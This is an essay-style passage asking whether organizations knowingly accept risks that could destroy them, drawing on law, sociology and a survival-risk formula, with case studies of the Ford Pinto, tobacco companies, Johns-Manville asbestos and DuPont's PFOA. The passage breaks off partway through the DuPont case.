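# Whether organizations knowingly accept risks that could destroy them

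## What it means for an organization to accept a risk knowingly

Organizations occasionally take survival risks, which are risks that could end them, for example through bankruptcy, closure or the death of their members. Scholars of business and government have long asked why. Sociologists and criminologists have approached the question by studying disasters and corporate crime, economists by studying incentives, and courts by asking who knew what, and when.

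Most firms usually avoid dangers that could destroy them, and many pay engineers, lawyers and auditors to look for trouble. But some have continued with a product or a plan after insiders pointed out the danger, and a few of those firms no longer exist. One explanation is amoral calculation, in which managers knew of the danger, weighed the possible harm to the organization against the gain, and went ahead because they expected to come out ahead. The cultural explanation is that the organization's routines and shared standards made the danger look acceptable to insiders. The cognitive explanation is that decision-makers misjudged the danger through ordinary errors of attention, inference or wishful thinking. Executives may also do well even when their firm fails, so its survival may never have been fully their own concern. Which explanation is right also matters for artificial intelligence,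 because some of the people who build the most capable AI systems have warned that these systems could endanger everyone, including their builders.

### Who has to know

"The company knew" can mean several things. An engineer may have worked out that a part can fail and told nobody. A dozen people may have had access to a test report that none of them read. Or the directors may have heard about the danger, along with an estimate of it, before they voted. Only the last case gives good reason to think that somebody weighed the danger against the money.

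In most civil lawsuits in the United States, the difference between an employee knowing something and the company knowing it hardly matters. A corporate-law text on Open Casebook explains that, under the law of agency, courts impute the acts of individual employees to the company. Crimes that require knowledge are harder to prove, so prosecutors have sometimes relied on a doctrine of collective knowledge, which adds together what employees know separately. The standard example is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash transactions that large, but the bank filed no reports until it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum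 of what all its employees knew. The bank could therefore know about both the cash and the reporting rule even if one employee knew only about the cash and another knew only the rule. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts and acquitted two former head tellers and the customer. The appeals court upheld the conviction.

Wilful blindness, by contrast, means taking care not to find out. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, text on FindLaw). A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer from a model sold abroad, which carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He missed the French company's patent and advised that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. The Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that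 a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, where a person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not. Savage and McCrary welcomed those limits in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech* (2012), at a time when prosecutors were increasingly using theories that did not require them to prove knowledge.

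These doctrines exist to assign blame, and some are better evidence of motive than others. A court can convict a bank based on its employees' collective knowledge, but that knowledge doesn't show that the bank weighed the danger against the gain, because at least one person or meeting must have considered both. Wilful blindness is closer to evidence of a calculation, since a manager who cancels a test because he expects a bad result has already roughly weighed the risk. Recklessness is the closest legal match to accepting a risk knowingly, because it requires knowing about the risk but not knowing that the harm will happen.

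Large organizations also keep their senior people ignorant without anyone intending it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this structural secrecy in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Division of labour, hierarchy and distance prevent people in one part of an organization from seeing what happens in another. Specialists write in technical language that outsiders only partly understand. Rules meant to spread information produce more paper than anyone reads, and the executive summaries meant to compensate leave things out. A warning in a large company's files is therefore weaker evidence of what its directors knew than the same warning in a small company's files.

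### The calculation as a formula

The phrase "amoral calculator" comes from Robert Kagan and John Scholz (1984), who interviewed American inspectors and the managers of firms they inspected, including foundries, refineries and nursing homes. They described three kinds of firm that break the rules. Amoral calculators break a rule when the profit exceeds the expected penalty. Political citizens are generally willing to obey but resist rules they think unreasonable. Incompetent organizations intend to comply but fail because managers misunderstand the rule or cannot get their staff to follow it. These types need different responses (penalties, negotiation and teaching, respectively), and Kagan and Scholz argued that using one response for every firm does harm wherever it doesn't fit the firm's type. They also noted that the types overlap. A calculating firm that cares enough about its reputation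 behaves much like a good citizen, and managers who broke a rule for money may later persuade themselves that the rule was foolish.

Kagan and Scholz were writing about law-breaking. A survival risk may be perfectly legal, but the calculator's reasoning carries over, and a formula makes it precise. Let B be the gain from going ahead, p the probability of a disaster, L the liability that the firm would then owe, and W what the firm is worth to its owners. Limited liability is the legal rule that owners lose at most what they invested, however large the harm their firm causes. If L exceeds W, the firm goes bankrupt, the owners lose W, and the remaining claims go unpaid. Owners who care only about expected money therefore go ahead if

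B > p × min(L, W)

where min(L, W) is the smaller of the two amounts.

Suppose that a firm worth $10 billion can gain $100 million by leaving out a safety measure, but doing so creates a 0.5% chance of a disaster that causes $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, which is two and a half times the gain. But the owners can lose only the firm. Their expected loss is 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, so they expect to come out $50 million ahead and proceed. The remaining $200 million of expected harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker, in this case victims whom the bankrupt firm cannot pay. Limited liability makes the gamble worth taking for the owners at any probability of disaster below 1%, whereas the threshold would be 0.2% if they had to pay for all the damage.

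Once L is larger than W, raising the damages further does nothing more to deter the owners. Their expected loss is still $50 million when the damages are $500 billion. Owners who reason this way also limit what they would give up to keep the firm alive. If the firm takes one such gamble a year for twenty years, it has nearly one chance in ten of ruin, even though each gamble was a good one by the owners' arithmetic. This largely resolves the puzzle about survival, because on this view survival is worth only W.

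Delay makes the owners' figure smaller still. If the claims would arrive only after twenty years, and the owners discount future money at 8% a year, an expected loss of $50 million shrinks to about $10.7 million in today's terms. Over twenty years they can also take much of the firm's value out as dividends, so that less of W is left for anyone to claim. Doubtful proof works in the same direction. Give the victims only one chance in four of convincing a court that the product caused their injuries, and the figure falls to about $2.7 million. With q for the chance that the claims succeed, r for the discount rate and T for the delay in years, the condition becomes

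B > p × q × min(L, W) / (1 + r)^T

Doubt helps the owners this much only if the claims all succeed or all fail together. If a quarter of the claimants win and the rest lose, the firm owes $12.5 billion, which is still more than it is worth, so the owners lose their whole stake, as they would with perfect proof.

Managers run the firm, but the formula treats it as if its owners did. Managers may have less at stake than the owners if their pay is safe whatever happens, or more if their careers and savings depend on the firm.

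### Whether managers calculate

Showing that a gamble would have benefited an organization does not show that anyone took it for that reason. Vaughan complained that scholars and regulators had assumed amoral calculation far more often than they had tested for it. Researchers had found that firms under competitive and financial strain break the law more often, and had assumed that their managers must have weighed the consequences and chosen to offend. Early case studies seemed to support this. In a famous price-fixing case among makers of heavy electrical equipment, executives said they had known their conduct was illegal. But these accounts were given after the event and collected by researchers who had set out to study something else.

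Vaughan found little support for the model in studies that looked more directly at the decisions. In a 1989 study of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, Peter Grabosky found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Sally Simpson concluded from interviews that managers mostly do not think about deterrence. Surveys that asked managers about hypothetical offences did find some deterrent effect in some situations, but the researcher in such surveys tells managers that the act is illegal and what the consequences might be, which seldom happens at work. Vaughan quoted the sociologist Harold Wilensky on critics who see "a taste for reckless adventure where there is only ignorance of risks".

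Vaughan's evidence also has limits. Public bodies have no shareholders and no limited liability, so Grabosky's cases provide little evidence about the formula above. A manager who does not weigh a risk carefully may still weigh it carelessly, knowing roughly that a thing is dangerous and roughly that it is profitable. Vaughan herself allowed that many decisions might fit the model, but argued that nobody had the data to tell. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, still count rational choice among criminology's working theories, alongside others that stress market pressure and opportunity.

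Vaughan's alternative is the best-known version of the cultural explanation. The central process she identified in her study of the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from a standard because nothing bad has yet followed. Near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but did not, can reinforce this process because each one looks like proof that the system can withstand the strain. If she is right, the threat of punishment will do little to deter people, because they believe they are following sound practice.

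Her account also implies that production pressure is weaker evidence of knowing risk-taking than it seems. Investigators often find that an organization was short of money or behind schedule, and infer that managers traded safety for time. Vaughan agreed that production pressure mattered a great deal at NASA, but argued that it shaped what engineers and managers saw as reasonable before they faced any conscious choice. We would therefore expect to find such pressure whether or not managers knowingly accepted the risk. The two explanations differ on whether anyone recognized the danger at the time.

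The cognitive explanation starts from how managers handle risk. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared what executives do with what decision theory recommends and found large differences. Managers' decisions were quite insensitive to probability estimates and depended heavily on whichever performance target they were focused on. Managers also distinguished sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they regarded as part of the job. Shapira's later book reports, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's description, that executives build scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. These findings are a problem for the amoral calculation explanation, because the result of the formula depends on p. In the example above, the owners gain $50 million on average if p is 0.5% and lose $100 million if it is 2%. A manager who treats both figures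 as "unlikely" may still make the profitable choice, but would not have reached it by calculation.

The same research suggests that managers avoid ruin when they can see it. Laughhunn and colleagues (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, studied the choices of 224 managers from the United States, Canada and Europe. When returns were below target and the possible losses were bearable, 71% preferred the riskier option. When the researchers then introduced ruinous losses for 75 of them, 64% switched to avoiding risk. March and Shapira later proposed that managers focus at any one time on either a target they hope to reach or a survival point, the performance level at which the organization fails. In their account, managers take risks to reach the target but become cautious when they focus on the survival point.

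In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) studied factory expansion as a risky decision at 11 Japanese shipbuilders between 1974 and 1995. When performance fell further below target, small firms expanded less. Large firms did not cut back, and on some measures they expanded more. Audia and Greve interpret this to mean that size protects a firm, so its managers focus on meeting the target and do not think of failure as close. The study covers only 11 firms in one industry, and building a factory is an ordinary commercial risk, very different from selling a product that might kill people. If the pattern holds more widely, though, managers of large firms are the least likely to notice a danger that could destroy the firm.

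These findings suggest that managers who accepted a risk to their firm's survival more likely failed to see that it could destroy the firm, or expected not to be ruined themselves. The findings count against the simplest explanation, that managers saw the danger clearly and accepted it for the money.

### Who bears the loss

A selfish decision-maker's best choice depends on who bears the loss. If outsiders bear it, such as customers or people living near a plant, and the firm faces no lawsuits or lost sales as a result, the loss does not enter the formula. Going ahead may then be very wrong, but it is not puzzling. If the firm bears the loss, its owners lose at most W, employees lose their jobs, and executives lose whatever they have not already been paid.

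Limited liability can shift financial losses to creditors, but it cannot protect people who risk their own lives. An amoral calculator who believes a craft has a fair chance of killing him should therefore refuse to board it unless he wants the prize very badly. When decision-makers do board, the natural inference is that they thought the craft was safe, whatever others had told them.

A loss can also fall on everyone. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The decision-makers would be among the victims, so self-interest gives them a reason to hold back, but a weak one relative to the stakes. A person who would accept a 1% chance of his own death in return for great wealth or fame has no more selfish reason to refuse when the same 1% chance applies to the whole species, even though the expected number of deaths rises from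 0.01 to more than 80 million. Legal liability does not make him more cautious, because no court would be left after an extinction to impose it.

### Telling the explanations apart

Documents written before the outcome are the best evidence, because memories shift once people know how things ended. A document that compares the cost of a fix with the expected cost of leaving the fault alone, and that someone then used to decide, is about the most direct evidence of amoral calculation available. Records of engineers repeatedly examining a fault and judging it acceptable suggest a cultural explanation. Missing records prove little either way, because people who fear lawsuits learn not to write certain things down.

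We can say that decision-makers weighed an analysis warning of a risk only if it reached them in a form they could follow. An analysis that never left a junior analyst's desk shows collective knowledge at most. If the decision-makers arranged for it not to reach them, that is wilful blindness, which is closer to calculation than to ignorance.

Insiders' decisions about their own money or lives are often better evidence of what they believed than what they wrote. Executives who sold their shares while reassuring the public probably believed the warnings. Those who kept their shares and lost a fortune probably did not, although people also keep shares for other reasons, such as a contract that forbids selling or the risk that a sale by the chief executive could start a panic.

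Whether the risk threatened the company's survival is the check that writers on corporate wrongdoing skip most often. Large companies repeatedly break the law and stay in business. Simpson and van Rooij recall that Edwin Sutherland, in a 1949 book, traced legal decisions against 70 of the largest American corporations and found enough repeat offenders to call some of them habitual. A company that can keep losing in court and still operate was not risking its existence each time. So one has to compare L with W as they stood on the day of the decision, using what people could have known about both at the time. A firm that gambled 1% of its value and lost may have behaved disgracefully, but it did not knowingly risk its own destruction. Nor did a firm that collapsed under claims that nobody could have foreseen when it made the decision.

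## The Ford Pinto and the cost-benefit memo

The Ford Pinto was a small, cheap car that went into production in August 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, and a rear-end collision could drive the tank forward onto a row of bolts and tear it open. The best-known account of the car is *Pinto Madness*, an article Mark Dowie wrote for the American magazine Mother Jones in 1977. It made the Pinto the standard example of amoral calculation.

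In Dowie's telling, Lee Iacocca, the executive behind the Pinto, insisted that it weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. He allowed about 25 months to produce it instead of the usual 43, so Ford started making the factory tools before it had finished the design. Crash tests then showed that the fuel tank ruptured easily. Ford sold the car anyway and spent eight years lobbying against Standard 301, a proposed federal rule on fuel leaks after crashes. Dowie put the burn deaths at 500 or more, possibly 900. Ford waited, he wrote, because it had valued a human life at $200,000 and worked out that an $11 improvement would cost more than the deaths it prevented, so paying survivors and widows was cheaper than fixing the cars.

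### What the memo calculated

Dowie's evidence for the calculation was a table in a seven-page Ford memorandum, which the magazine also reproduced in *11 vs burn death* (1977). Ford's staff had compared the cost of a change to vehicles' fuel systems with the harm it would prevent:

| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | 200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | 67,000 | $12.1 million |
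| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | 700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars changed | 11 million | 11 | $121.0 million |
| Light trucks changed | 1.5 million | 11 | $16.5 million |
| All costs | | | $137.5 million |

Ford rounded the cost down to $137 million, which is still nearly three times the benefit.

This cannot be the calculation behind the Pinto. The table covers 12.5 million vehicles, but Ford was building about half a million Pintos a year. Its heading refers to a rollover test, in which engineers turn a car over and measure how much fuel leaks, while the Pinto's problem was rear-end collisions. The $200,000 came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, which published a figure of $200,725 in 1972, when the Pinto had already been in production for more than a year.

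The legal scholar Gary Schwartz challenged the popular account of the case in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). According to the trade magazine WardsAuto's summary of his findings, Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators, it covered rollovers of all American cars and light trucks, and it left out what Ford might owe to accident victims. Dowie told his readers that Ford sent the memo to the Department of Transportation, but he still treated it as the reason Ford kept selling an unsafe car. He also wrote that company accountants had found settlements cheaper than retooling, but the memo is the only comparison of lives with dollars that he reproduced.

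An amoral calculator would have counted only Ford's own vehicles and only the harm that Ford expected to pay for. The memo instead includes the full assumed cost of each death, whoever bore it, and the expense of changing other manufacturers' vehicles as well as Ford's. Regulators use roughly the same method to decide whether a rule is worth its cost to the public, although Ford had a commercial interest in the answer.

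The memo's result also depended heavily on its assumptions about injuries and the value of a life. Dowie quoted a burn specialist, Andrew McGuire, who estimated that car fires injure about ten people for each one they kill, while Ford had assumed one. With 1,800 injuries at $67,000 each, the benefits would rise to about $158 million and exceed the costs, although some of McGuire's injuries may have been milder than the ones Ford priced. Raising the value of a life to about $690,000 and keeping Ford's other figures would also make the benefits exceed the costs. Regulators had good reason to distrust the memo, but it does not show that Ford had compared the cost of fixing the Pinto with the cost of lawsuits over fires.

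### The evidence in Grimshaw v. Ford

Better evidence of what Ford's managers knew comes from a lawsuit. In May 1972 a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles per hour. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns. Her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe and permanent disfigurement. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the smaller figure in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

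Ford had crash-tested prototypes and two production Pintos, partly to see whether the car would meet the proposed federal rule. The tanks leaked at 21 miles per hour. A rubber bladder inside the tank prevented leaks at that speed, and a Pinto with two reinforcing members in its rear structure passed the test at 20. The court listed the price of each possible change, from $1.80 a car for cross-members to $9.95 for moving the tank above the axle and shielding it. For $15.30 a car, Ford could have combined a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle housing, a better bumper and eight more inches of crush space. The court accepted that this would have kept the tank safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour, about the top of the estimated speed range for the crash that killed Gray.

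Harley Copp, a former head of Ford's crash-testing programme whom Ford had dismissed, testified that top management knew of the danger and the cheap remedies but went ahead to save money. Two engineers had complained to him in the late 1960s that management would not alter the design if the change cost anything. One vice president had admitted to Copp that he knew the test results, and another chaired a meeting in April 1971 at which they were discussed. The evidence about Iacocca is less clear. The court found that the results had gone up the chain of command to the people who approved the car, the last of whom was Iacocca. But when Dowie asked a Pinto engineer whether anyone had told Iacocca, the engineer said no, because anyone who did would have lost his job.

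The April 1971 meeting also produced the closest thing in the case to a documented decision to trade safety for money. In a financial review of the proposed federal rule, Ford's engineers had said they expected that many Ford models might need either a bladder or a "flak suit", a rubber layer to protect the tank, at $4 to $8 a car. They recommended waiting until 1976 to add these parts, which would save $10.9 million over 1974 and 1975. According to the court, the managers at the meeting decided to defer the work.

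That review is incriminating, but it contains only the gain, B, from the basic formula. The engineers did not estimate how many people would burn during the delay, or what juries would award them. They also reported that recent crash tests had made the cheaper remedies look more promising than expected, and they hoped further work might make the bladder unnecessary. The deferral did not change what happened to Grimshaw, because even without it the new parts would apparently have arrived with the 1974 models, too late for a car built in October 1971.

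The court described Ford as balancing "human lives and limbs against corporate profits". But it was reviewing a jury's verdict, so it had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, and it acknowledged that much of that evidence was circumstantial. Schwartz disputed some of the supposed remedies. According to the account of Schwartz's work in *Polishing up the Pinto* (Danley, 2005), Ford first planned to put the tank above the axle but dropped the idea, partly because it did not suit the hatchback. Witnesses disagreed about whether the bladder was practical.

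The trial still established that managers with the power to change the car knew it failed a test they expected the government to impose, and that they turned down or postponed improvements that cost a few dollars. Cost was very probably a main reason. But nobody has produced a Ford document that compares those savings with the cost of the lawsuits the company expected.

### Whether the Pinto stood out

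Engineers make cost compromises on every car, so it matters whether the Pinto was unusually dangerous. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group that has long criticized Ford, says NHTSA counted 38 fire crashes and 26 fire deaths, a small fraction of Dowie's estimate. Danley, citing Schwartz, reports that the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year per million cars on the road, against 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto's overall death rate was slightly below average for its class.

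Fires after rear-end collisions are the fairer test, and the Pinto did worse on it. From 1975 to 1980, its rate of fatal accidents of this kind was about 22% above that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against relying on this figure. The comparison group included the Volkswagen Beetle, whose tank was not in the rear, which makes the Pinto look worse than it was. But the figure also counts some later Pintos that Ford had already improved, which makes the car look better.

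Crash test results were also mixed. In 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove other cars into a parked Pinto and a parked Chevrolet Vega, its main American rival, at just under 40 miles per hour, and both cars' fuel tanks leaked. But the Vega had passed other rear-impact tests for fuel leaks that the Pinto failed. Most likely, the Pinto was somewhat less safe than its rivals in one uncommon kind of accident and about as safe otherwise.

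### Why the recall office left it on the road

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, examined original documents and interviewed people involved. They concluded that nobody at Ford ever made a "decision" to market an unsafe car, and that the Pinto came out of the routine work of separate departments responding to the rest of the industry and to regulators. This version of the cultural explanation fits the design stage reasonably well. But the April 1971 deferral is hard to describe as anything other than a decision, even if those present thought they were deciding when to comply with a rule rather than whether to sell a dangerous car.

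The fullest account from inside Ford covers the years after the Pinto's launch. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Dennis Gioia (1992) described his time as the company's recall coordinator, a job he took in 1973. As a student he had protested against the Vietnam War and the conduct of big business. He inherited about 100 active recalls. When deciding whether to flag a new problem, he looked for frequent failures or a directly traceable cause, and the few reports of burned Pintos showed neither.

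Then he saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot and was disturbed enough to bring the case to his department. Everyone, including him, voted against a recall. The department did not yet know about the pre-launch crash tests, which at least two vice presidents had known about since 1971 or earlier. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy would explain that gap even if no one hid the results.

When the test results did reach the office, the staff reopened the case and compared the Pinto with competing cars. They judged it "the worst of a bad lot", but not by a wide margin, and again voted against a recall. Gioia does not claim ignorance as an excuse for this second vote. He wrote that by then the evidence that people would probably die in the car was more compelling than before.

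Gioia's explanation is cognitive. People in busy jobs rely on scripts, mental templates they use to recognize a situation and decide how to respond. His script for recalls did not include ethics, and after months of suppressing his emotions, he did so routinely. Photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died disquieted him, but he did not single out the case. His account may be self-serving, since he was explaining his own conduct years later. But it is hard to believe he privately thought the car was a firetrap, because he owned a Pinto the whole time he was handling the reports and then sold it to his sister.

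Money may still have influenced recall decisions indirectly. The safety researcher Drew Rae (2015) argued in *New Yorker article*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that a "traceable cause" meant a pattern that would persuade colleagues to agree to a recall and executives to approve it, so the test was never purely technical. If Rae is right, the executives' reluctance to spend could have shaped what counted as a defect without anyone in the office calculating costs. Gioia's essay is also weaker evidence about the car's design, because he joined Ford two years after production began and took his account of the memo from Dowie.

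### Whether Ford is still to blame

In correcting the legend, some writers have come close to clearing Ford of blame. According to Fortune's *A radical look at auto safety* (2015), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that Ford had engineered the Pinto no differently from other cars of its time and that its safety record was similar. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2016) dismissed his article as seductively reductive. Gioia now teaches that Ford had an ethical obligation to recall the car.

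The critics have a strong point about a plastic shield that Ford left out of the Pinto. Dowie reported that before production began, Ford had tested the shield, which weighed a pound and cost a dollar, between the tank and the bolts, and that the tank survived. In 1978, after NHTSA had found the car defective, Ford recalled about 1.4 million Pintos and near-identical Mercury Bobcats and fitted a plastic shield in the same place, along with a longer filler pipe. Other small cars were also poor, but that is a weak defence for omitting such a cheap part. It was no defence to the product-liability claim in Grimshaw, where the court held industry custom irrelevant to whether the design was defective.

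Danley's subject is the moral question, which the legal outcomes do not settle. In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over the deaths of three teenagers in a 1973 Pinto, but that trial was largely about how Ford had handled the recall. One can reject the story that Ford put a price on lives and still think its managers were careless enough with other people's safety to deserve punishment.

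### Whether Ford risked its survival

Ford's net worth was $7.7 billion at the time of the trial, and its profit for 1976 was $983 million. The original $125 million award equaled about 1.6% of that net worth and 13% of that profit. The reduced award of $3.5 million was less than 0.05% of net worth. (The court's own percentages are about a tenth of what they should be.) If each of the 26 deaths in NHTSA's count had led to an unreduced punitive award of $125 million, the total would have been $3.25 billion, less than half of Ford's net worth. Nobody in 1970 had reason to expect even one such award. Ford complained on appeal that even $3.5 million was many times the highest award that any California court had upheld.

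So L was well below W, and limited liability did not make the gamble more attractive. Ford could expect to pay whatever the courts ordered, apart from what its insurers covered. In hindsight, the saving looks like a poor bargain. Fitting the $15.30 package to two million Pintos would have cost about $31 million, while the judgments from the Grimshaw crash alone came to $6.6 million, so five such crashes would have used up the saving. Insurance would have raised that number, since by Dowie's account Ford had to pay only the first $2 million of a claim. Even then, about 16 cases would have been enough if the victims in each won at least $2 million. A manager who cared only about money and foresaw the verdicts might well have fixed the car.

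When people at Ford talked about the company's survival, they had other dangers in mind. Iacocca had pushed for the Pinto because he thought Volkswagen and the Japanese makers would otherwise take the whole market for small cars. Henry Ford II, the company's chairman, told reporters that the proposed safety standards would "shut down the industry". He was lobbying, and probably exaggerating. But Gioia, who was not lobbying, remembered thinking that Ford could not recall every car with a potential problem and stay in business. He was working there during the 1973 oil crisis, when layoffs were expected and the Pinto was one of the few Ford cars suited to the crisis. Anyone at Ford who worried about the company's future had more reason to keep selling the Pinto than to recall it.

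## Tobacco, asbestos and DuPont: harms whose costs came decades later

Lung cancer usually appears after decades of smoking, and asbestos disease often appears 20 to 40 years after a worker first breathes the dust. A company that sells such a product can therefore earn money from it for a generation before people file claims. The people who get sick must also work out what caused their illness, whereas anyone burned in a Pinto knew at once what had happened and which company had built the car.

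### What the cigarette companies knew

American cigarette makers left unusually good evidence of what they knew and when. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature for the company and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. That December, after researchers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice, the heads of most of the large companies met in New York with a public relations firm. On 4 January 1954 they published an advertisement, the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research.

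By the late 1950s, few people inside the industry doubted that smoking was dangerous. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories and reported that all but one of the people they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, wrote in 1962 that the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming and the evidence on the other side scant. A year later Addison Yeaman, the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote that his company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Yeaman was a senior executive who put the danger in writing himself, whereas in the Pinto case it is still unclear whether anyone told Iacocca about the crash tests. Yet in 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

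The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under an anti-racketeering law. Judge Gladys Kessler issued her *Final Opinion* in 2006. According to a later ruling in the same case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), she made more than 4,000 findings of fact after a nine-month trial and held that the government had proved its case by "overwhelming evidence". She found that the companies had suppressed research, destroyed documents and manipulated nicotine to keep people addicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She found Liggett, the smallest defendant, not liable. An appeals court unanimously upheld her finding of liability in 2009, according to a timeline by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an anti-smoking group.

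The companies had argued that the promises in the Frank Statement were sincere in 1954 and that they had kept them by funding research for decades. They did spend a great deal on research, but lawyers had a say in which projects got the money. In *Seven Days to Go*, Mooney highlights the judge's remarks on how central the lawyers were to the scheme. Letting lawyers supervise the science implies a concern about lawsuits, so the executives were at least considering what they could lose if the truth came out.

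The tobacco companies hardly needed to estimate the probability of ruin, p. A company that sold little except cigarettes would have lost nearly all its value, W, by giving them up, so the gain from carrying on, B, was close to W. The expected loss from carrying on was at most p × W, so the owners did better by carrying on even if ruin was very likely. The companies also decided against telling smokers the truth, which would have cost much less than closing down.

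### How the gamble paid

Smokers began suing in 1954, and for the next 40 years no smoker collected any damages. The companies refused to settle and outspent the people suing them. Juries tended to blame smokers for smoking, especially after Congress required warnings on packets from 1966. In the 1990s the states sued for the cost of treating sick smokers, so the companies could not blame the plaintiff for choosing to smoke. By then leaked company papers had also shown what the industry knew.

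In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, to keep paying for as long as they sold cigarettes, and to stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters. The other four states had already settled for about $40 billion. Together the settlements averaged a little under $10 billion a year. Americans were buying about 23 billion packs a year, so the settlements cost roughly 43 cents a pack, and the two largest companies promptly raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. The payments also fall when sales fall. The settlement therefore worked much like a tax on smokers, although the companies lost some customers to the higher prices.

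It also gave the states a reason to want the companies to survive. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and the company warned that it might go bankrupt if it had to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. More than 30 state attorneys general asked the court to lower the bond. The Illinois Supreme Court later threw out the verdict.

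The 2006 racketeering judgment cost the companies little. The government had sought $280 billion of their past profits, but an appeals court ruled this out before the trial ended. Judge Kessler therefore neither fined them nor made them fund programmes to help people quit, as CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported. She ordered them to publish corrections, which did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Altria, which owns Philip Morris USA, reported net earnings of $8.1 billion for 2023.

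Nobody in 1954 could have predicted these terms, but an executive who guessed that the large payments were 40 years away and that smokers would fund most of them would have been right.

### Johns-Manville

Johns-Manville, the largest American maker of asbestos products, also hid what it knew, and later went bankrupt. In 1933 its directors settled 11 lawsuits by sick workers for about $30,000, on condition that the workers' lawyer bring no more. In 1935 the president of another asbestos company, Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to Johns-Manville's lawyer, Vandiver Brown, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and Brown agreed. In 1949 a company doctor, Kenneth Smith, advised that miners whose X-rays showed early lung disease should not be told as long as they could still work. A warning label would have cost almost nothing, but the company did not use one until 1964.

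The company filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. Its ordinary business was still profitable and it had a net worth of about $1.1 billion, but it faced some 16,500 lawsuits. Its consultants expected about 52,000 in all, at a cost of $2 billion, which exceeded its net worth.

The managers of the 1930s and 1940s knew that asbestos dust was making people ill, but they probably did not foresee the company's bankruptcy. Their own employees could mostly claim only limited workers' compensation. The claims that ruined the company came largely from people who had worked with its products elsewhere, such as insulation workers and shipbuilders, and a federal appeals court did not clearly establish that manufacturers owed them a warning until 1973. Even in 1982, the consultants' estimate was far too low, as more than 900,000 people have since filed claims. Amoral calculation fits the concealment well,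 but the cognitive explanation fits the bankruptcy better, since the managers misjudged how much the claims could cost.

Even foresight might not have changed much. At the 8% discount rate in the earlier example, losing a $1.1 billion company after 47 years counts as a loss of about $30 million on the day of the decision, even if the loss is certain.

Most of the loss fell on people who had not made the decision. People who held shares in 1982 saw their stakes shrink when a trust for the victims took up to 80% of the company. The victims did worse, because the trust ran short of money and cut its payments to 10% of each claim's assessed value in 1995, and later to about 5%. The business survived, and Berkshire Hathaway bought it in 2001.

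### DuPont's three options

The case of the chemical company DuPont comes closer than the tobacco and asbestos cases to putting a figure on what the danger was worth to the company at the time. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating, at a plant in West Virginia, and released PFOA into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct a choice that DuPont's managers made in 1984.

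By then DuPont's scientists had known for two decades that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. They also knew it built up in human blood and did not break down. In 1981 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, reported eye and nostril defects in the young of exposed rats. DuPont then checked the babies of seven women who had worked with the chemical and found eye and nostril defects in two. It moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the public. In 1984 its employees quietly collected tap water from nearby communities and found PFOA in it.

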